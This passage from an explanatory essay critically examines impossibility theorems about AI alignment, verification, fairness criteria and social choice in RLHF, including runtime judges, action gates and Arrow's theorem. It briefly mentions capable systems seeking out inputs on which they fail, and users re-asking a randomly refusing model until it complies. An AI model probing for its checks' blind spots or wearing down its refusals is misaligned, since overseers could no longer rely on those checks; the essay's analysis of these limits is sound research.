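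The Max Planck Society broadened the claim further in its press release for the paper. The headline was *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, although the text said that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would do harm.

A proof that nobody can determine whether a system is safe does not show that it is unsafe, but some papers also treat it as if it did. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from the halting problem that sufficiently general AI will behave unpredictably, and conclude that misalignment is inevitable. But a program that runs an arbitrary computation and can only display "yes" or "no" may be impossible to predict and still be harmless, because both answers are acceptable. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also test a remedy, a diverse population of agents that keep one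 another in check, by analysing 1,029 comments from ten ethical debates between language models. The open models changed their opinions more often than the proprietary ones. This is evidence about how easily models influence one another, not about whether misalignment is inevitable.

### A checker that may reject safe programs

The governance function in *The Two Boundaries* must finish on every program and answer "allow" if and only if the program complies with the policy. Rice's theorem rules out such a function, but a regulator rarely needs one that exact, because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. Admitting an unsafe program may cause harm, while rejecting a safe one usually means somebody has to rewrite it.

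Suppose a company's policy is that no program may pay out more than £100 per run. Its checker reads the text of each program and admits the program only if every loop repeats a fixed number of times and the payments would total £100 or less even if every one of them happened.

| Program | Complies? | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pay £5, ten times | Yes, it pays £50 | Admit |
| Pay £30, ten times | No, it pays £300 | Reject |
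| Pay £60 if today is a weekday; pay £60 if today is at the weekend | Yes, it pays £60 | Reject |
| Try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until n² + n is odd, then pay £1,000 | Yes, it never pays | Reject |

The checker always finishes and admits only compliant programs, but it rejects two programs that comply. The weekday program can make only one of its payments, but the checker counts both. The program that tries whole numbers never pays, because n² + n equals n(n + 1), which is always even since one of two neighbouring numbers must be even. A more sophisticated checker could recognise both cases, but by Rice's theorem any checker that always finishes and never admits a violation must reject some compliant programs. How much this matters depends on what people need to run. The weekday program, for instance, could be rewritten to pay £60 every day, and the checker would admit it.

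*The Two Boundaries* accepts that a restricted language can make a policy decidable but limits what programs can express. It proposes letting programs compute anything but only request actions, with a gate that checks every request. The gate only needs to read the request, for example to see whether it carries the required permission, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. The paper acknowledges that this guarantees that the system enforces its policy, not that the policy is good.

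The paper also concludes that no content filter can determine in general whether an output violates a rule about meaning. This goes beyond Rice's theorem, which concerns everything a program might ever do, whereas a filter examines one finished text. Filters do make mistakes, largely because nobody can define "harmful" exactly, but that is not a computability problem.

### Systems built to stop

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AI systems and conclude that engineers should build systems from parts with proven properties. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, a program called a judge could check whether the output is acceptable for each of the 2^L possible inputs. That is about a million checks for 20 bits but about 10^301 for 1,000 bits, which no computer could complete. Melo and colleagues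 therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with an approved default, so every final output passes the judge.

Loops can undo this guarantee. A language model produces text until it generates an end marker, which might never come, so operators limit the number of steps. But an agent program may then call the model repeatedly in an outer loop that has no limit. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, proposes a counter for the whole system, or a final state that the system must reach and cannot leave.

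The title of the 2025 paper is too optimistic, because stopping isn't enough to make alignment decidable. A program could take any whole number n, run a fixed second program for n steps, and print "bad" if the second program has stopped by then and "good" if it hasn't. The first program stops on every input, but deciding whether it can ever print "bad" means deciding whether the second program ever stops, which is the halting problem. The neural network can be checked because its inputs also have a fixed length, so there are only finitely many cases.

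Melo and colleagues add that a decidable question can still have an unwelcome answer, because a system that always stops may turn out to be misaligned. They also say that the main practical difficulty is writing the judge. If the judge wrongly approves harmful outputs, the guarantee would still hold but would be useless.

### What "perfect" means

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) concludes that a safety-critical AI system is "a logical impossibility". The paper defines a policy (a rule that assigns an output to each input) as perfectly safe if it causes zero harm on every possible input. Commercial aviation, which Yao credits with about 99.9999 per cent safety, would not meet this standard either.

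Yao argues that the results also hold when a small error rate is acceptable. One theorem states that checking a policy remains coNP-complete for any tolerance below the smallest possible non-zero error rate. This means that no known general method is fast in the worst case. But a tolerance that small permits no failures, so the theorem still covers only the requirement that a policy never fail. For example, if all inputs are 10 bits long and equally likely, one failure among the 1,024 inputs is an error rate of about 0.1 per cent, and the theorem applies only to tolerances below that.

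As inputs get longer, the theorem covers a narrower range of tolerances. With inputs of 30 bits, roughly four characters of text, there are more than a billion possible inputs, so a tolerance of one in a billion allows a failure and the theorem no longer applies. Yao draws the opposite conclusion, placing this tolerance, which high-stakes uses might require, inside the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system.

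Random testing shows how much difference it makes to allow a nonzero error rate. If a system passes 299 tests on randomly chosen inputs, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such inputs is below 1 per cent. Showing an error rate below one in a billion with the same confidence would take about three billion tests. That is a lot of testing, but the number of tests depends on the tolerance rather than on the system's complexity. Yao objects that capable systems may seek out the rare inputs on which they fail, so average performance is the wrong standard. This is a serious argument against relying on random tests, but it needs evidence about how such systems behave, which a worst-case theorem doesn't provide.

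In another of Yao's theorems, the fraction of safe policies is one in N, where N is the number of possible behaviours, because the theorem assumes that exactly one behaviour is safe. For yes-or-no answers to 16 possible inputs there are 65,536 behaviours, so only one in 65,536 would be safe. If safety instead requires particular answers to three of the inputs and leaves the other 13 free, one behaviour in eight is safe.

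Yao also claims that the safe policies of a common type of neural network have measure zero, meaning that a random choice of the network's parameters would almost never produce one. As the main text states it, this theorem has a simple counterexample. A tiny network outputs wx + b, or zero if that is negative, for inputs x between 0 and 1, and any output above 1 counts as catastrophic. With w = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the output never exceeds 0.7, and it stays below 1 if both parameters change by up to 0.1. A region of parameters is therefore safe, and a random choice can land in it with nonzero probability. The proof sketch shows that a small change can make a policy unsafe if it is on the boundary of the safe region, but it doesn't show this for policies well inside the region.

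Yao's own experiment illustrates the effect of allowing a tolerance. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 1 per cent. Such policies were rare, but random sampling still produced some, and developers train their systems rather than choosing them at random.

The second paper, Yao's (2025) *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, concludes that perfect alignment is impossible for networks flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. For the most common networks, the "catastrophes" in the proof lie on the boundaries where the output starts to change at a different rate. Yao treats these catastrophes as harmful failures, but they need not be harmful. A speed limiter that follows the driver's request up to 100 km/h and then holds steady has such a boundary at exactly 100, and that boundary makes it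 safe. Yao also argues that because a type of network can represent dangerous functions, any useful network of that type must behave dangerously. But a trained network is only one of the functions its type can represent. The corollaries, which rule out automated verification, interpretability and AI-assisted alignment research, all depend on these two steps.

### Whether there is a theorem at all

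*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) presents a trilemma about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. According to the trilemma, no RLHF system can represent diverse human values, withstand manipulation and changed conditions, and remain computationally feasible at the same time.

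Sahoo and colleagues call their work a position paper, but its abstract includes the words "we prove". The body has no numbered theorem and no proof. It contains three definitions, an "Informal Trilemma Statement" and several complexity estimates, which they describe as "complexity sketches". The main formula for the number of operations appears in a list of contributions without a derivation. Yet they answered yes to the conference checklist question about whether every theoretical result had a complete and correct proof.

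The definitions also fall short of the informal claim. Sahoo and colleagues call a policy representative if the trained system's estimate of the policy's average value to the population is nearly correct. If 90 per cent of people rate a policy 1 and 10 per cent rate it 0, an estimate of 0.9 is perfectly representative, even though the policy gives the minority nothing. Estimating an average also doesn't require the enormous samples in the paper. For ratings between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 18,500 people gives the average for one policy to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Comparing many policies takes a larger sample, but the size needed still doesn't grow with the population.

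The practical worry may still be justified. If developers collect feedback from a small group of similar people, their models will probably reflect that group's preferences. But this is a claim about current practice, so surveys and experiments can test it, and developers can change how they collect feedback.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, use the name "Alignment Trilemma" for a different set of three aims: improving the measured objective, making sure that the objective represents the real goal, and preserving the improvement under new conditions. They describe theirs as an engineering checklist, not an impossibility result, and accept that a method may improve on all three. Readers who see "the alignment trilemma" in a policy document should check which one it refers to, because only Sahoo and colleagues claim an impossibility, and they don't prove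 it.

### Computer-checked proofs and unproved assumptions

If a paper contains a theorem, a program such as Lean or Rocq can check every step of its proof. Once the program accepts the proof, the derivation is settled, but a reader still has to check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper's prose.

Lean's treatment of division shows the difference. In its standard mathematical library, any number divided by zero is zero. Suppose somebody enters the usual definition of positive predictive value, correct flags divided by all flags. A tool that flags nobody in group A then has a value of 0/0 = 0 there. If it flags ten people in group B and is wrong about all of them, its value there is 0/10 = 0. Lean would accept a proof that this tool satisfies predictive parity, although there are no flagged people in group A to compare. Lean would, however, reject Chouldechova's identity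 if its author left out the condition that at least one flag is correct. Her equation fails under Lean's convention for a tool that flags only people who will not reoffend. Checking by computer thus exposes a missing condition in a derivation but not an unsuitable definition. (The accountability theorem, the subject of a later section, has gaps of both kinds.)

*The Two Boundaries* cites 454 theorems that Rocq has checked, with no unproved steps. Rocq's check confirms the derivations about the paper's mathematical model of governance, but it can't establish that a particular company's software matches the model. An auditor would have to examine the software to determine, for example, whether any action bypasses the gate.

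The assumption in "given assumption B" may also be an open conjecture. Phrases such as "unless P = NP" or "under standard complexity assumptions" indicate one, and the reader should look up its current status. For instance, a paper published before October 2026 may present the exponential time hypothesis as a safe premise.

Authors sometimes leave such a premise out. A diagram in *The Alignment Trap* shows the work needed to verify safety growing exponentially with capability, but the coNP-completeness theorem doesn't establish exponential growth. It implies only that no method takes polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) if P ≠ NP, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. The diagram has lost the support of the exponential time hypothesis, which was researchers' usual reason for expecting exponential growth in problems of this kind. Verification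 may still be impractical for large systems.

### A carefully stated result

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, ask whether an AI can help people who want to protect themselves without also helping those who want to harm them. They model the conflict as a game in which the defender's loss is the attacker's gain. Both players know the payoffs, but neither may have enough computing power to find the best strategy. The AI has enough and gives advice. Three requirements then conflict:

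- Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the advice enables the defender to compute the best defensive strategy.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the advice doesn't enable the attacker to compute the best attacking strategy.
- No situational awareness: the AI can't tell the players apart, and both receive the same advice along with everything they need to interpret it.

A small game shows how the proof works. A guard can protect one of two warehouses. East holds goods worth 3 and West holds goods worth 1, and an attack succeeds only at the unguarded warehouse.

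| Guard's loss | Attack on East | Attack on West |
|---|---|---|
| Guard is at East | 0 | 1 |
| Guard is at West | 3 | 0 |

The best defence is to guard East with probability 3/4, which limits the average loss to 0.75 whichever target the attacker chooses. If the AI announces this, the attacker can see that both targets yield the same and that the best attack must therefore mix them. If the attacker chooses East with probability q, the guard loses an average of 1 − q by guarding East and 3q by guarding West. These are equal when q = 1/4, which is the attacker's best strategy.

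Anyone can solve this game without advice, but when there are thousands of options, the hard part is finding which ones belong in the best mix. The defender's strategy reveals this, and the attacker then only has to solve a system of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues prove that this shortcut works in all generic games. These are games without certain coincidental ties, and almost every game is generic. They also assume that the attacker can solve the linear equations and every problem the defender can. Public advice that always helps the defender therefore always lets the attacker find the best attack.

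The theorem's proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture, but the proof that its axioms are independent does. Mattsson and colleagues show that any two of the axioms can hold together, using an AI that advises the defender privately, one that advises everyone publicly, and one that gives no advice. Giving no advice satisfies non-maximal harmfulness only if there are games that the attacker can't solve alone. This requires DET, a class of problems that includes solving linear equations, to be strictly smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that it is, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes are equal, the attacker never needs advice, and the theorem holds for a reason unrelated to the AI.

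Even if DET is smaller than P, many real attackers wouldn't need help, because an ordinary computer can solve these games in polynomial time. Mattsson and colleagues therefore give a second example, in which a defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets. The best attack depends on whether the strengths can be split equally. Strengths of 3, 5 and 8 can, because 3 + 5 = 8, but there is no known fast, general way to check long lists. For these games, the axioms are independent only if P ≠ NP.

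The axioms also use "harm" in a narrow sense. The attacker learns the best attack, but a defender who follows the advice still loses no more than the strategy guarantees. In the warehouse game, the average loss is 0.75 whether or not the attacker has learned anything. In larger games, the defender gives up the chance to profit from an attacker's mistakes. The advice can harm people who never receive it or don't follow it, but the model includes only one defender, who receives and follows it.

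Public advice can help the defender in another model, where the AI knows a fact about the world that the players don't. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game with four equally likely situations. Revealing the situation would help the defender in two of them and the attacker in the other two. If the AI always reveals the situation, the defender's average payoff stays at 0.5. If the AI reveals it only when this helps the defender, the average payoff rises to 0.75, even though both players hear the same announcements.

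Mattsson and colleagues discuss several ways around the impossibility result. A provider can give the AI situational awareness by vetting users, as some developers do when they first release their most capable models only to approved organisations. The AI might also ask follow-up questions or use a person's history. The value of such information depends on how much the AI can verify and how hard it is to imitate a defender, and collecting it reduces users' privacy. Encryption could make advice readable only by a known defender. The AI could also give less precise advice, but this would make it less helpful and might put its developer at a commercial disadvantage. Finally, researchers can change the formal model to allow repeated conversations, or conflicts in which one side's loss isn't exactly the other's gain. More realistic models don't always favour the defender. In one of the paper's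 examples, the mere presence of a well-meaning AI changes the attacker's behaviour and lowers the defender's payoff from 3 to 2.

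## Testing the axioms: which must be accepted, and how weak can they be?

A correct proof binds only the people who accept its axioms. Once the proof has passed, a reader can put each axiom through four tests:

- Drop it. If the other axioms still conflict, rejecting this one achieves nothing. If they don't, look at what has become possible.
- Weaken it. Find out how much less the axiom must require before the conflict disappears.
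- Ask whether anyone would hold it without the theorem. An axiom loses much of its claim if a plainly good system could violate it.
- Try a rival. A different requirement may meet the same concern without the conflict.

To see how weakening an axiom works, suppose the committee from the first section may act whenever two-thirds of its members agree. The conflict remains, because the members can still split evenly. If half the members are enough, the conflict disappears, because one side always has at least half. When an impossibility disappears at the first relaxation, it may only reflect an axiom that was worded too strictly. It carries more weight if it survives several relaxations, because weaker axioms are harder to reject.

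### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden looks for fairness criteria that a perfectly fair predictor could violate. Fairness can't require a predictor to meet such a criterion, so a theorem that uses it as an axiom doesn't show that fair prediction is impossible. Because people disagree about whether any real predictor is fair, Hedden uses an example with coins.

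Everyone is randomly given a coin and sent to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and the task is to predict who will toss heads. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads for anyone above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method can be expected to do as well.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with 0.6 coins and 10 with 0.4 coins. If the tosses come out exactly as the labels predict, these are the results:

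| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, tossed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Flagged, tossed tails | 3 | 4 |
| Not flagged, tossed heads | 1 | 4 |
| Not flagged, tossed tails | 7 | 6 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share flagged | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of people who tossed heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
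| Average score of people who tossed tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The predictor violates every criterion on Hedden's list of eleven from the literature except calibration, including balance, equal error rates, predictive parity and demographic parity. The base rates are equal, so the fairness theorems can't explain these violations. The predictor makes more mistakes in room B because everyone there is a borderline case, while most people in room A are clear cases.

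Hedden claims only that violating one of these criteria is not in itself unfair. A violation may still be evidence of unfairness, such as a tool's reliance on a proxy for race. On this view, an auditor who finds unequal error rates has reason to investigate but hasn't yet shown that the tool is unfair.

The example also doesn't prove that fairness requires calibration. It only rules out the other criteria. Hedden mentions a variant in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and each coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. A calibrated predictor then has to base its scores on the room, although many people think a fair predictor should ignore group membership. Hedden would be inclined to give up the ban on using group membership.

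Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on the context. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, which normally involves leaving one group worse off. In their first case, a recommendation system violates Chouldechova's weaker form of calibration (the same outcome rate at each score) and leaves one group worse off. In their second, a decision-maker uses scores that violate this condition, but no group is worse off because the error rates are equal.

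### The reply that people are not coins

Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi accept Hedden's logic but doubt that it matters for machine learning. As Hertweck (2023) explains in *People are not coins*, we can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but we can't rerun a defendant's life, so a recidivism tool has to rely on what other people with similar records did. Fairness criteria might still be necessary for predictions based on other people's behavior.

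The difference is real, but Hedden has a version of the argument that partly addresses it. In this version, the people scored by any perfectly calibrated predictor of real behaviour, such as loan defaults, are randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, yet the predictor treats nobody unfairly because of their room. This works even if the predictor learned from other people's data. But as Hedden acknowledges, a randomly assigned room is unlike race in the COMPAS case, because race influences people's lives and therefore what is in their files. It remains open whether error rates matter for such groups in particular.

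### For and against equal error rates

Long argues that equal false positive rates are the wrong aim even for such groups. His example is a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers don't know people's heights, so they exclude everyone whose stride is over a certain length. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. In Long's invented figures, the organisers wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who are short enough and 40 of the 80 men who are. To equalise these rates, they would have to admit some men while excluding women who were no more likely to be too tall.

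Long then supposes that the authorities give money to defendants flagged as being at high risk of rearrest, instead of detaining them. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for black defendants than for white defendants, so fewer black defendants would get the money. Long concludes that fairness depends on setting a threshold that gives proper weight to the people who may suffer from a mistake. Calibration matters because it makes the threshold represent the same risk in every group.

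This is a strong objection to equalising false positive rates for its own sake. But it relies on how risky people look on the available evidence, which may be more misleading for some groups than for others. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, discusses Hedden's argument alongside Grant's 2023 defence of equal error rates, which starts from this concern and changes the definition of a mistake. Hedden counts a mistake whenever someone with a 0.75 coin tosses tails. Grant asks whether the predictor classified the person correctly at the time. Someone holding a 0.75 coin was likely to toss heads, whatever happened next, so on Grant's definition the predictor makes no mistakes in either room and the coins are no longer a counterexample.

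Courts are different because a low-risk defendant may look high-risk on file. Unemployment, for instance, counts against a defendant and is more common in some groups. Grant's criterion requires low-risk people in every group to have the same chance of being mistaken for high-risk people. Grant accepts that this normally still conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, so it answers Hedden's argument without removing the impossibility. The criterion is also harder to audit, since records show who was rearrested but not how risky each defendant was.

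Stewart suggests another way to compare criteria, by asking what each would require if it had to hold for every possible group. Some groups contain only one person, whose reoffending rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, so a score calibrated for every group must predict perfectly. Balance would require only that all reoffenders get the same score, and that all non-reoffenders do too. A score of 0.2 for every reoffender and 0.9 for everyone else would satisfy it. Anyone who drops calibration and keeps balance therefore needs another requirement to rule out scores that rate non-reoffenders as riskier than reoffenders.

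### How far calibration can be weakened

An earlier section showed that the conflict with balance survives when base rate tracking replaces calibration. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, give a small example of how much weaker base rate tracking is. Two groups have three members each. In the first group, two members reoffend and everyone scores 5/6. In the second, one member reoffends and everyone scores 1/2. The scores are not calibrated, because they are 1/6 too high in both groups, but they satisfy base rate tracking, which requires only that the error be the same in each group. Balance fails, since non-reoffenders average 5/6 in the first group and 1/2 in the second.

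Stewart and colleagues also consider a ratio version, in which each group's average score must be the same multiple of its base rate. They state, without giving the proof, that this version also conflicts with balance unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, but there are more exceptions. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders, y that of reoffenders, p the base rate and k the multiple. The ratio requirement is (1 − p)x + py = kp. If this holds for two different base rates, x must be 0 and y must equal k, but k need not be 1. A tool that gives every reoffender 0.8 and everyone else 0 meets both requirements, and so does one that gives everybody 0. These exceptions hardly help a designer, because a tool that scores even one non-reoffender above zero still cannot meet both requirements.

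The same algebra shows how much the axiom must be weakened. When balance holds, the gap between two groups' average scores is y − x times the gap between their base rates. If non-reoffenders average 0.3 and reoffenders 0.6 in both groups, and the base rates are 50 and 40 per cent, the average scores are 0.45 and 0.42. The scores then differ by 0.03, while the base rates differ by 0.10. Base rate tracking requires these two gaps to be equal, but a weaker axiom that only requires the group with the higher base rate to have the higher average score is compatible with balance.

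That weaker axiom may not be worth having, since this tool underestimates the first group by five percentage points and overestimates the second by two. Nielsen and Stewart propose a more careful weakening, called spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies it, and it can hold alongside balance in some nontrivial cases. The conflict therefore survives some weakenings of calibration but not all, and a defender of the impossibility must explain why a fair score has to satisfy something stronger than spanning.

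### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the conflict by applying the two requirements to different things. They require calibration of the score and equal error rates of the yes-or-no decision based on it. Here is an example with 100 people in each group, in which a court flags everyone who scores at least 0.5:

| | First group | Second group |
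|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 35 | 28 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 10 | 12 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 15 | 12 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 40 | 48 |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| Score of everyone flagged | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Score of everyone not flagged | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Each score equals the reoffending rate of the people who have it (rounded to two places), so the scores are calibrated. Both groups have the same threshold and the same error rates. Predictive parity still fails, because 78 per cent of flagged people reoffend in the first group and 70 per cent in the second, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

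This doesn't work at every threshold. If the court flagged only people who score at least 0.75, it would flag nobody in the second group. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that it works if and only if, in both groups, the reoffending rate is at or above the threshold among flagged people and below it among everyone else. More informative data make this condition easier to satisfy. On COMPAS, their method removed the differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. In a lending example, it earned the lender more profit than leaving out sensitive information did, and creditworthy people were more likely to get loans.

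As Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge, equal error rates generally require decisions that differ from the most accurate ones, even when the score is calibrated. Some people whose risk is above the threshold on the best available estimate will go unflagged, or some below it will be flagged. Long's objection therefore still applies in another form, because the threshold is the same for everyone but the scores have been made coarser so that it produces the desired result. A regulator can have both calibrated scores and equal error rates if this loss of accuracy is acceptable.

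### Arrow's theorem and human feedback

When the people who compare a model's answers in RLHF disagree, the training has to combine their preferences, much as an election does. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, therefore applies Arrow's theorem to it. In the form given by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, the theorem rules out any collective ranking rule that meets all of these conditions when there are three or more options:

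- Unrestricted rankings: the rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- A consistent result: the collective ranking compares every pair of options and is transitive, so if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
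- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences always prevail.

Mishra's own figures show where the difficulty comes from. Of the people giving feedback, 30 per cent rank three outputs in the order 1, 2, 3, another 45 per cent in the order 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25 per cent in the order 3, 1, 2. So 55 per cent prefer output 1 to output 2, 75 per cent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 per cent prefer 3 to 1. Majority voting on each pair goes round in a circle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that such cycles are exactly the cases in which no reward model (a formula that gives each answer a number) can represent the majority's preferences. (Mishra's text names output 1 as the winner under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, but output 2 has the most, with 45 per cent.)

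Mishra concludes that there is "no unique voting rule" for training AI while treating everyone equally. That is not Arrow's result. The theorem shows that no rule meets all the conditions, and dropping any one of them makes room for at least one rule:

| Condition dropped | A rule that meets the others |
|---|---|
| No dictator | Copy one person's ranking |
| Unanimity | Return the same fixed ranking whatever people prefer |
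| Independence | Borda count: in each person's ranking, an option gets one point for every option below it |
| Transitivity | Hold a majority vote on each pair |
| Unrestricted rankings | Hold a majority vote on each pair, but only where cycles can't arise |

Treating everyone equally is also easy, since the Borda count does it.

Weakening unanimity helps little. In 1972 Robert Wilson replaced it with the condition that people's rankings can put any option above any other. Besides dictatorship, this allows only odd rules, such as one that always reverses one person's ranking. Some apparent relaxations don't weaken the axiom at all. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) measures unanimity on a scale from 0 to 1 and proves that full independence with any score above zero still produces a dictator. A rule scores above zero in every election exactly when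 it satisfies ordinary unanimity, so this result restates Arrow's theorem.

That leaves independence, which Conitzer and colleagues say must be weakened if no individual or small group is to hold a veto. Ordinary training on human feedback already violates it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the standard method ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues give an example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), in which five people choose a colour. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red, so blue wins. Now add green. The three rank the colours blue, red, green, and the two rank them red, green, blue. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second, so red wins with 7 points to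 blue's 6 and green's 2, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

Part of the independence axiom is compelling even without the theorem. A language model can produce many paraphrases of an answer, and the number of paraphrases in the training data shouldn't affect which answer wins. The full axiom is harder to defend, because where people rank a third option may show how strongly they feel about the other two. In the colour example, nobody ranks red last, but two people rank blue below even green. A developer who wants to avoid answers that some users strongly dislike might therefore prefer red. The economist Eric Maskin has proposed a weaker axiom, which lets the group's ranking of two options also depend on how many other options each person ranks between them.

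Giving up independence leaves a choice between rules that can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and then elects A by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs, a method that resolves a cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, elects B. Developers may choose a voting rule without noticing. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce each comparison to a majority verdict before training, which replaces the Borda count with a rule that counts how many majority contests each answer wins. Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rule. This is good advice, and the example with 23 voters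 supports it better than Arrow's theorem does.

### Restricted preferences, intensities and chance

The remaining ways round Arrow's theorem change the rule's inputs or outputs. For example, majority voting can't produce cycles if everyone's preferences fit a single scale. Suppose a chatbot can give a short, medium or long answer, and each user has a favourite length and likes answers less the further they are from it. Then nobody ranks the medium answer last, and with an odd number of users, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking. This is plausible for length but not for questions with several dimensions. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) compares such restrictions to a common assumption in alignment research, that people rank answers by a weighted sum of known features. But with two features, three answers that don't lie on a straight line can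 be ranked in any of the six possible orders, depending on the weights, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

Restricting the reward model instead of people's preferences can cause a developer to lose unanimity as well as independence, although Arrow's theorem doesn't require losing both. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues about reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of features. Even when everyone prefers one answer to another, the trained model can rank them the other way round. It uses the same weights for all comparisons, and the weights that best fit the rest of the data may get the unanimous pair wrong.

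Mishra's second theorem also depends on what preferences people may have. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can accept all preferences, respect unanimity and give at least two people each the final say over a private matter. In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Because Prude decides what he reads, "nobody" must rank above "Prude". Because Lewd decides what he reads, "Lewd" must rank above "nobody". Both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so the ranking is circular and every option ranks below another.

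Mishra's version, about three statements on a political party, contains no such circle. One person ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1, so they disagree about outputs 1 and 2. Choosing output 2 would respect both unanimity and the rights Mishra describes. Sen's theorem is correct, but the conflict in his example arises because Prude and Lewd each care about what the other reads. If users care only about their own chatbot's behaviour, personal settings can respect every user's private preferences.

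The developer could instead ask everyone to rate how much they like each answer, and add up the ratings. The order of two answers then depends only on their own ratings, the result is always transitive, unanimity holds and there is no dictator. But the developer has to assume that a point on one person's scale is worth the same as a point on another's, which is a value judgement. Ordinary comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. If 60 people slightly prefer one answer and 40 strongly prefer another, the developer sees only that the first won by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, collecting two comparisons from each person instead of one provides enough information to account for such differences.

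Ratings also give people a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. The first person can pull the average down to 4 by reporting 0. The median would stay at 6, so the first person would gain nothing by exaggerating, but the median ignores most of the information about how strongly people feel.

Finally, the rule may choose at random. A maximal lottery assigns a probability to each answer so that no other lottery would beat it, on average, in a majority vote. For Mishra's three outputs the probabilities are 50, 40 and 10 per cent. This lottery ties with always giving output 1, because output 2 loses to output 1 by 10 percentage points and comes up 40 per cent of the time, while output 3 beats output 1 by 40 points and comes up 10 per cent of the time. It also ties with always giving output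 2 or always giving output 3, so no mix of the three can beat it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions adapted to random choice. In the colour example the lottery always picks blue, with or without green.

An even simpler rule is to pick one person at random and follow that person's preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats this as a leading example of a rule that gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question would be unfair to one side, so random choice may suit such questions. It suits safety rules badly, because if a model refuses a dangerous request only half the time, the user can keep asking until it complies.

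### Population ethics and the danger of adding axioms

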